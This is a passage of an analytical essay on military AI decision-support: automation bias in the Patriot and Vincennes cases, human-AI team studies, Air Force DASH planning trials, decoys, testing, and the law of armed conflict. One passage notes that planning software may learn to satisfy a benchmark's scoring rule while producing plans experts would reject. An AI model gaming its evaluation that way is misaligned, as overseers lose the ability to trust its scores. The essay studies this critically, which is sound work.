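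Better software can make this worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes a study in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI system read job applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that similarly found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved two hundred correct recommendations in a row has reasonably learned that checking them is a waste of time.

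### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Air defence has used automation of this kind for decades. The US Army's Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, described it as having automated operations with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In automatic mode it is closer to an autonomous weapon than to an advisory system, but its crew, much like the users of an advisory system, must notice a wrong classification in time.

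During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had begun working on the system in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired on it in self-defence.

Commanders then wanted another check before the system fired again, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile, found the F-18 instead and destroyed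 it.

The second look was a real procedure run by a person, and it failed because he did not know or did not remember what his order would do. Hawley puts much of the blame on the Army, which had trusted the system naively after the 1991 Gulf War, reduced the crews' experience and training, and taught them rote drills. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

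Hawley's account only partly supports the case for expertise. After 35 years he was no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, because people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within a minute. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

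The crew of the USS Vincennes ignored correct data. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft. The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the airliner was first detected. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter, and 290 people died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

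The first mistake concerned transponders, which answer a radio query with an identifying code. An operator picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor did not find the flight. The control room was dark, the flight was late and a time zone change added to the confusion.

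A second error followed in the last minute. The airliner was climbing, as the ship's displays showed, but a crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) attributes this to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects data that do not fit. The captain's main air-defence adviser, an experienced and highly qualified officer, passed the report on without checking the display in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

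The commanders who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist thought the adviser's last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the issue, since the aircraft was approaching and not answering warnings.

The investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' account of the case as algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Crowe wrote that the sensor data were accurate but that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. So the crew had no recommendation to reject. They overlooked correct data about the aircraft's height, which is arguably worse for the idea that experienced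 people will notice when something is wrong.

Advice to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to what the machine showed. The operators in both cases lacked calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. Agreement among the Vincennes crew may have been weak evidence, as it was with the Rangers in Khowst. Three others on watch supported the belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently.

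The people who design and buy the software share some of the responsibility. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to both accidents. The details partly support his argument. The Vincennes's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and the Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which also compares the two systems, concludes from another case that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots, who are highly trained.

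However, accidents are a poor guide to how often review fails, because the armed forces investigate when an operator shoots down an airliner, but rarely when an operator doubts a false track and holds fire.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Experiments that count successes as well as failures give a better idea of the balance between them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

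When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a commander does with a decision-support system.

The pattern is the same with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size of 0.53. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks, and the results varied too widely for the average to predict what would happen in any particular headquarters.

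Some results are exceptions to the average. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of people alone and AI alone. In a 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they could not establish that dividing the work was the cause.

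The argument that experts will catch the machine's errors is harder to defend when the software is more accurate than the person reviewing it, as it was in the Nellis planning trial. These experiments suggest that, on average, the reviewer will then make more bad overrides than good ones.

### When review pays

How good a reviewer has to be follows from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of the software's strike recommendations that are right, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Without review, the force acts correctly in a share *a* of cases. With review, it acts correctly when the reviewer accepts a right recommendation, which happens in *a*(1 − *f*) of cases, or rejects a wrong one, which happens in (1 − *a*)*d*. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

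*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d* > *a*

Subtracting *a* from both sides and rearranging gives

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 9 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one for most rejections to be correct. If it is right 97 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than about 32 times as likely.

Suppose that software with 97 per cent accuracy recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 970 are right and 30 wrong. A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong ones (*d* = 0.5) and only 5 per cent of the right ones (*f* = 0.05) stops 15 bad strikes but also blocks about 48 good ones. The accuracy of the final decisions falls from 97 per cent to just under 94.

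That calculation treats the two errors as equally bad, which few people would accept. Killing a family beside a timber lorry is usually worse than letting a launcher go. If a wrongful strike is *k* times as bad as a wrongly withheld one, review pays when

*k* > *af* / ((1 − *a*)*d*)

For the reviewer above, the right-hand side is 0.0485 divided by 0.015, or about 3.2. So although review lowers accuracy here, it is still worth having if a wrongful strike is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a wrongly withheld one. The table shows how this threshold rises with the software's accuracy.

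| Share of recommendations that are right (*a*) | *d*/*f* needed to raise accuracy | *k* needed if *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.97 | about 32 | about 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 |

The West Point results give a rough idea of what real people achieve. On the same assumptions as before, the cadets ended with the right answer in about 69 per cent of trials where the advice was wrong, and with the wrong answer in about 12 per cent of trials where it was right. Their *d*/*f* was therefore about 6, enough to improve on a machine that is right less than about 85 per cent of the time. With a machine that is right 97 per cent of the time, their review would be worthwhile only if a wrongful strike were at least five or six times as bad as a wrongly withheld one. Many people would put the ratio higher, so the review could still be justified by the gravity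 of wrongful strikes, even though the cadets would not be more accurate than the machine.

The table keeps *d* constant as the software improves, which is probably too generous to the reviewer. The experiments on accurate automation suggest people check less as the machine gets better, so *d* is likely to fall just as the required ratio rises. *a* has to describe the software's accuracy in the field, against an enemy trying to fool it. A model that scores 97 per cent on the vendor's test images may do much worse against decoys, in which case review is worth more than the test score implies.

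The value of *k* changes from case to case, mainly because a rejection need not be final. If the vehicle in the valley is parked and shows no sign of being about to fire, a reviewer with doubts can ask for another satellite pass, and a mistaken rejection causes a delay of a few hours. If it is a launcher with its missile raised towards a crowded barracks, that delay may lead to as many deaths as a wrongful strike would.

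## Whether a more accurate machine should decide alone

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, said at a roundtable in July 2026 that people should leave a decision to AI once AI makes it better than they do (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). But testing must first give people confidence in the machine, he added.

Suppose tests show that a program tells launchers from timber lorries better than the analysts do. If the analysts review its output, their mistaken rejections may outweigh the errors they catch, and some of the launchers they spare will fire. If the analysts choose the targets themselves, they will also hit more lorries than the program would. On this view, requiring a human expert to decide leads to more deaths, and a commander who cares about civilians should want to drop the requirement.

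Speed is another argument for letting the machine decide alone. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* points out that as long as a person makes the decision, the whole process runs at human speed, however fast the software is. The essay applies this only to a narrow class of decisions, starting with cyber defence, where attackers now often exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a day. There is usually more time to make a decision about a parked vehicle.

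### Meehl and statistical prediction

The idea that experts should defer to a better predictor is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do. A clinician can study the case and form an opinion, or a clerk can put a few facts into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies of such forecasts, including whether students would do well and whether parolees would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

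*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 paper by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas.

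One reason formulas can outperform experts is consistency. An expert may weigh the same facts differently at different times of day, whereas a formula always gives them the same weight. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even crude formulas that gave every factor equal weight often predicted outcomes better than experts.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula might predict from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he'll stay at home. In 1989 Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which experts were free to make such exceptions. The experts made too many, and more of their corrections were wrong than right. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern with modern AI, in that people tend to make the results worse when they have the final say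 over a system that performs better than they do.

These studies are strong evidence about tasks in which somebody had already decided what to predict, the outcome eventually became known, new cases resembled old ones, and few of the people concerned were trying to defeat the formula. Military decisions often differ in all four respects.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known military evidence for Kendall's view is the 2025 Nellis planning trial. The best software took less than a minute and scored 97 per cent for viable plans, while people took 19 minutes and scored 48 per cent. The trial was the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH 3), a series of two-week experiments in which programmers build planning tools and military operators try them out. According to the official account on DVIDS, the American military's public media service, six company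 teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. They had to produce plans for problems such as long-range strikes, electronic warfare and moving aircraft to another base.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said that his team saw no hallucinations, or made-up outputs. But he added several qualifications in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one junior participant with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. They worked under time pressure, with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. So the 48 per cent reflects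 the performance of capable people working partly outside their expertise, and does not show how specialists in those problems would have done.

However, the tools had no experience of the scenario either, and they received the same 20 or so pages of briefing as the people did. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure, but the best tools did not. In a real war, staffs would also face problems they had not trained for, and a commander can't always wait for the right specialist.

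The 97 per cent also depended on human work. Ohlund said the winning company had cleaned up the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The time of less than a minute does not include that preparation. In a headquarters, where reports arrive late and in different formats, people or software would have to keep doing it.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. Suppose that seven tools each had a true success rate of 90 per cent and each produced 30 plans. The chance that at least one tool would get 29 or more plans right, a score of at least 97 per cent, is about three in four. The software's lead was probably real, though its size is uncertain, because luck of this kind could raise a score from 90 to 97 per cent but could hardly raise one from 48 to 97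 per cent.

More importantly, the score is hard to interpret because the official account does not define "viable", though it lists risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes as factors the tools considered. A plan can work within such limits without being the best available or worth carrying out, and it may fail once the enemy reacts. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

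Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and nobody caught its errors, only about 67 per cent of plans would be free of mistakes (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67). A high score on one step is therefore weak evidence that software could do the whole job alone. People who got each step right 48 per cent of the time would do far worse, so the calculation does not favour human planners.

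The software compared less well with people in the earlier rounds. In the first, it made about as many errors as they did. In the second, in July 2025, the task was to choose the best available weapon for each target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Error rates were again similar to human ones, and about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, so the quality of the advice depends heavily on which solutions the software ranks first.

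The errors were subtle. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that some tools proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. Cloud can prevent such weapons from detecting their targets. An officer without experience of them might well approve such a plan, because the rest of it could be correct.

### What the 2026 rounds add

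In May 2026 the Air Force linked several companies' tools so that one program's output became the next one's input. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), an official account, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the software. The team had also practised for a week by then, which may explain part of the gain. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the data was continuing and early trends showed faster decisions. Neither account gives a viability rate.

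Another round followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account, again gives no figures comparing people with machines. The scenario became more realistic, with changes to the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) during the exercise. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to a commander's real work but harder to score, so a figure like 97 per cent may not be available for them.

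None of these published results settles whether an expert should review the software's plans. To find out, the Air Force would have to compare the software alone with the same software plus a specialist who has time to check its plans. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News that people and machines together would outperform either alone, but the average result of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled is evidence against that prediction.

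Whether a machine is better also depends on the task. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior adviser in US Army intelligence, who said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "earned its place" but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Damchik called analysis partly an art. That is a poor reason on its own, since clinicians defended their work against Meehl in the same way. Still, his distinction fits Kendall's condition. A force could let software label vehicles without letting it judge what an enemy brigade is preparing to do.

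### Unfamiliar conditions

Defenders of human experts reply that a high average score can hide poor performance in unusual cases. Suppose a program is right in 97 per cent of familiar cases and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while an expert is right in 85 per cent of familiar cases and 70 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, the program scores 92.3 per cent overall and the expert 83.5. The program has the higher overall score as long as fewer than 37.5 per cent of cases are unfamiliar.

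A force that gave the familiar cases to the program and the unfamiliar ones to the expert would score 94.3 per cent, better than either alone. So even if the reply is right about unusual cases, it supports dividing the work rather than having an expert review everything. The division works only if somebody can tell which cases are unfamiliar. The software may give a decoy as high a confidence score as a real launcher, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that people see exceptions that aren't there.

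Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division gave each staff section language models trained on military doctrine and used them in a demanding field exercise in April 2026. The brigade did not use the models to develop courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", Bell said in *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (Breaking Defense, 2026). It used AI instead to process more than 25,000 battlefield reports in ten days and to send out initial orders in under half an hour. Battalions had their defensive plans ready 72 hours early, and the staff had more time for war-gaming.

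Bell's criticism is one commander's opinion of the models he had that spring. It does not apply to all planning software, because the DASH tools were built for planning and could work out routes. It may not apply to newer language models either.

This reply weakens as models improve. In the second DASH round, a single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. Programmers can add weather to a model once they know it is missing. In DASH 3, the unfamiliar problems hurt people's performance more than the software's, which casts doubt on the assumption that humans are naturally better at coping with surprise.

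The reply still holds when the decisive fact is not in the data. A liaison officer, for example, may have heard an hour ago that a displaced family has moved into the valley. No model, however well it reasons, can use that report until somebody enters it.

### Feeding the system false signals

Enemies constantly manipulate the evidence a machine relies on, by building dummy launchers, transmitting false radio traffic and parking real launchers under trees, whereas students do not usually manipulate their school records to defeat a statistician's formula. Kendall raised the possibility of decoys in ChinaTalk's interview *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, recorded six days into the war with Iran. He said the first strikes had hit mostly fixed targets known in advance, whereas the next phase would involve assets that Iran had dispersed and sometimes concealed.

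A War on the Rocks article applies this to headquarters. It argues that an enemy could use decoy formations and spoofed signals to make the software produce a false picture without hacking it. A headquarters that had cut most of its analysts would then process that picture quickly, with few people left to check it. The article cites no test in which an AI-assisted staff was deceived more often than a traditional one.

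People are easy to deceive too. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade experienced German commanders that the main attack would come near Calais. Many of them still believed this after the landings had begun. Software that compares radar, infrared and radio data from thousands of places might have detected that something was wrong.

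The better argument against letting the machine decide alone is that its errors would be shared. If every headquarters uses the same model, a tarpaulin that fools it in one valley will fool it in every valley. An enemy who obtains a copy, or a similar commercial model, can also test disguises in private until one works. Human analysts differ more from one another, so the same trick is less likely to fool them all. That protection disappears if the analysts see only the model's output or have learned to defer to it.

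Better models do not necessarily weaken this reply. They will detect today's decoys, but the enemy can also use better models to design new decoys. A score from last year's test is therefore a less reliable guide to how the system will perform against an opponent who has had a year to study it.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. They conclude that the Chinese military especially values decision-support systems because it sees them as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* adds that the leadership distrusts its chain of command and wants AI to make up for limited combat experience.

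The requests show what the Chinese military wanted to buy, which may differ from what it has put into use. Most were for small, quick projects, and the collection contains no classified documents. The reasoning behind the requests is still the same as Kendall's, that the weaker the officers are, the sooner a machine will outperform them. Inexperience is not unique to China, as the Australian Army's own admissions show.

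But weak officers are also the least able to notice when the machine is wrong. War on the Rocks calls Chinese headquarters an inviting target for deception for this reason, and Probasco and colleagues advise the United States to invest in deceiving Chinese sensors. Some of the requests were for software that would predict political tensions from news and social media posts. An adversary can plant false posts far more cheaply than it can build dummy launchers. If AI gives a poorly trained staff better plans on most days but leaves it helpless when the enemy deceives the machine, the harm may outweigh the usual benefit.

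### Choosing aims and acceptable risk

Meehl's formulas predicted outcomes, but a parole board would still have to decide whether to care more about public safety or the prisoner's freedom. A military decision likewise requires a value judgement that no prediction can supply.

Suppose software estimates a 30 per cent chance that an enemy launcher will fire tonight and kill ten soldiers, and a 20 per cent chance that a strike on it will kill a family of five. Striking now would prevent three expected deaths among the soldiers and cause one among the civilians. Even if both estimates are perfect, the decision also depends on how much risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians, what destroying the launcher would contribute to the war, and what the law permits. Two commanders could therefore accept the same estimates and reasonably disagree about whether to strike.

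Kendall's test does not apply to this part of the decision, because there is no outcome to score it against. War on the Rocks therefore leaves decisions about risk and cost with the commander, even in a headquarters that AI has made much smaller.

Kendall could answer that a commander can make these choices in advance. In the second DASH round, software ranked its options according to the commander's stated intent. If a commander sets a limit on civilian risk, software may apply it more consistently than an exhausted officer would. So the reply to Kendall does not show that a person must approve every strike.

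However, instructions given in advance do not cover every situation. A launcher may be parked beside the only generator that powers a hospital, or ceasefire talks may have begun an hour ago. Somebody then has to notice that the instruction no longer reflects what the commander wants. Models may become very good at this, and at predicting what a particular commander would choose. But however much AI improves, correctly predicting a commander's choice does not show that the choice is a good one.

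This argument for expertise is weaker than it first appears, however, because it shows only that somebody with proper authority must choose the aims, and a newly elected defence minister has that authority without any military skill. Officers' expertise helps them to foresee the harm and expense of pursuing an aim and to judge whether force can achieve it, but it gives them no special insight into how many soldiers' lives a civilian's life is worth.

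### Who certifies that the machine is better

If testing must establish that software decides better, as Kendall requires, experts are needed to write realistic tests and recognise good answers. This is easy in chess, because the better player wins more games. Military plans seldom have such clear results, since a force carries out only one plan and never learns how the others would have turned out.

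*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) presents a benchmark, or standard test, of 50 artificial planning scenarios for military AI. It lists as its main risk that the scoring may reward plans that would not survive expert review. The "viable" label in the DASH rounds could have the same flaw. A company whose software learns to satisfy a scoring rule will get a high mark even if an experienced planner would reject its plans.

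*WARBENCH* (2026), a test of how language models make military decisions, reduces the work experts have to do. Experts turn legal and tactical requirements into detailed marking rules, which a language model then uses to mark the plans. This lets a few experts assess thousands of plans. But the marks are only as good as the rules, and a consideration the experts left out will not affect the score.

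Testing for rare, serious errors requires many cases. To be 95 per cent confident that software makes a particular serious error less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers need about 3,000 representative cases with no such error (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If an expert needs half an hour to establish the right answer in each case, the test requires 1,500 hours of expert work. Testers have to repeat some of this work whenever the supplier changes the model or the enemy changes its methods.

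The certification argument is a sound reason to have experts test the software, but not to put an expert behind every decision. In the May 2026 experiment, the Air Force asked its operators to act as "expert evaluators" and look for faults in the software's reasoning while the programmers sat behind them. A few dozen such people at a test centre might certify a system that hundreds of headquarters use. Testing may need even fewer experts where sensors can later confirm what a vehicle was, or a calculation can show whether an aircraft had enough fuel.

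The argument will probably weaken as models learn to write tests and find one another's mistakes. It will not disappear soon, because a model that checks a similar model may miss the same mistakes, and someone has to establish that the checker works. A force that accepted Kendall's proposal would therefore still need some officers who could plan an operation without the software, but it would have abolished many of the jobs in which officers now learn to do so.

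## Why law and responsibility call for a competent human

Under Kendall's proposal, accuracy determines who should decide. Two arguments for keeping a person in charge do not depend on that person being more accurate than the machine. The first comes from the law of armed conflict, which places duties on people and judges them by what a reasonable commander would have done. The second is the moral argument that when a state kills, somebody must be able to give the reasons and answer for them.

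### Four duties and where software enters them

Most of the relevant rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have never ratified it, but both accept distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A missile launcher qualifies by its nature, but a school qualifies only if the enemy is using it for military purposes. An attacker who is in doubt about that must, under the protocol, presume the school is civilian. Software can label an object as a military objective and give the label a score, but the law sets no percentage at which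 doubt ends, so a person has to decide whether a score of 97 per cent leaves any doubt about a particular vehicle.

The duty of constant care requires armed forces to try to spare civilians throughout their operations, so it covers the staff who assemble a target list as well as the pilot who drops the bomb. Software may hold that list, and it might not warn anyone that an entry is ten years old.

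Under the rule of precaution, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. Software can propose the weapon and timing. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a headquarters with a drone overhead and a day to spare has to do more than a platoon under fire. This standard can also support using AI, because a commander who doesn't use an available program that compares old targets with new satellite images may have failed to do everything feasible.

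Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. It applies to the harm that remains after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. Machines usually contribute a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of how many civilians the strike will kill or injure.

### The reasonable commander

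The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its commentary on the protocol, allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" over proportionality, guided by common sense and good faith. That margin is limited by a standard that the lawyers Ian Henderson and Kate Reece describe as "objective but qualified". It compares the decision with the one a reasonable military commander, with suitable training and experience, would have reached on the information reasonably available at the time.

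The idea draws heavily on the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him in force. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because it judged him on the situation as it had honestly appeared to him. The standard thus excuses an honest mistake, provided that the commander had adequate grounds for the belief.

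When a commander's belief rests on what a screen showed, whether it was reasonable depends on whether the commander had good grounds for trusting that information. An officer who does not know what a collateral damage estimate leaves out will struggle to judge this. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, illustrates how little time there can be to decide. At 2.47 in the morning, a commander receives a target recommendation from an allied country's model, with a confidence of 0.94 and 90 seconds to authorise it. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours building the picture behind it. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander improvises some questions and authorises the strike, which goes well, and the article attributes this to luck. A court applying the reasonable-commander test would have to ignore the good result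 and consider what the commander had grounds to believe.

The Cove adds that published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies to such a recommendation. Among the allies, Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles use "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All of this guidance rests on the same duties, but none of it specifies what the officer should do with the 90 seconds.

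Under Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, commanders must also prevent and punish breaches by their subordinates, and they are themselves responsible if they had information that should have alerted them and did not take feasible steps. This doctrine, known as command responsibility, fits software poorly because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A commander's responsibility for a bad recommendation therefore has to rest on the commander's own decision to rely on it. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, such as recklessness, so an officer who honestly believed a wrong label may not be guilty of any crime, although the state can still owe reparations.

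### A strike at the edge of a village

Suppose the long vehicle is a launcher, and its crew has parked it at the edge of a village. Planning software proposes bombing it at two in the morning and estimates three civilian deaths. Three houses are within lethal range, and using a population table's figure of four people per house at night, the software calculates that 12 people would be there. At those distances, about one in four would die.

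The commander asks where the figure of four people per house comes from, and learns that the table uses a prewar census. A liaison officer has reported displaced families sleeping in the village, about 12 people to a house. That puts 36 people in the three houses and raises the estimate to nine deaths. A weapons officer then points out that the launcher is probably carrying a fuelled missile, which would also explode and put two more houses within range. That raises the number of people at risk to 60 and the estimate to 15 deaths. Real collateral damage models often leave out such secondary explosions. The software's arithmetic was correct, but its estimate was a fifth of what the staff's knowledge implied.

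A smaller bomb would be little use as a precaution, since the missile would do much of the damage. But if the crew has to drive to open ground before launching, the commander can wait and strike there, perhaps killing no civilians. The law requires the commander to wait if that is feasible.

Perhaps it is not feasible, because intercepted orders show that the crew will fire from the village within half an hour at a barracks where 200 soldiers are asleep. Only then does the commander have to decide whether 15 civilian deaths would be excessive. Many officers would think not. But if the soldiers can reach shelter in ten minutes, the case for striking is weaker because stopping the missile saves fewer lives. If the launcher has already fired, there will be no second explosion, so the estimate falls back to nine deaths. But destroying an empty launcher may bring so little advantage that nine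 deaths would plainly be excessive, so the strike could be unlawful even though it would kill fewer civilians.

Better software might have done some of this by processing the liaison officer's report and accounting for the missile fuel. In this headquarters, people supplied both facts because one of them knew the village and another knew launchers.

### How a figure changes the decision

A rough estimate can alter a decision even when everyone knows it is rough, because people who see a figure first tend to adjust too little from it afterwards. Psychologists call this anchoring. A commander who starts with an estimate of three deaths may raise it only to five after hearing about the displaced families, while one who heard about the families first would have said nine.

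Policy can strengthen an estimate's anchoring effect. American forces used to set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from a higher level. The reported value for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30, and the Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army lawyer, explains that the cut-off was meant only to determine when commanders had to refer a decision upwards, not to define lawful harm. Critics reply that an officer who sees an estimate below the cut-off will easily mistake it for permission. In the village, with a cut-off of ten, the software's underestimate of three would have let the commander approve the strike without a superior's review, which a figure of 15 would have required.

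The worry is older than AI. During the Vietnam War, American officials used a computerised scheme called the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages for enemy presence and government control. The inputs were subjective and sometimes manipulated, and the scores missed much of what was happening on the ground. The legal scholars Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll argue that decision-support software goes further than earlier technologies, which left legal reasoning to people, because it takes part in that reasoning.

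Calculation can inform a proportionality judgement, although some critics conclude that proportionality must never rest on it. A commander with no estimate may simply assume that the street is empty, which is a worse estimate. Staff can also compare a written forecast with the number of people who died. If strikes on villages keep killing several times the forecast, they can correct the population table, as long as someone counts the dead. But whether the forecast harm is excessive is still a value judgement that the law assigns to the people who plan or decide on the attack, and a program that returned the verdict "proportionate" would be making it for them.

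### Answering for a killing

In his 1972 essay *War and Massacre*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that hostile treatment of a person must be justifiable to that person. A soldier can say to an enemy gunner, in effect, "I am shooting because you are shooting at us." Nobody could offer a comparable justification to a family killed because a model scored their lorry at 0.94 and an officer clicked on it. Robert Sparrow's paper *Killer Robots* (2007) adds that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Sparrow thought autonomous weapons would violate this condition because nobody could fairly blame the programmer, the commander or the machine.

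Having a person approve each strike does not by itself solve Sparrow's problem for decision-support systems, because it identifies someone to blame even when blaming them would be unfair. A person can fairly answer for a killing only if they understood what they were authorising and could have refused. These are largely the same conditions under which approval amounts to judgement.

When those conditions fail, the human operator becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the operator absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and the people who built it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and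 the pilots mishandled an aircraft that automation had been flying for them. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about pilot error.

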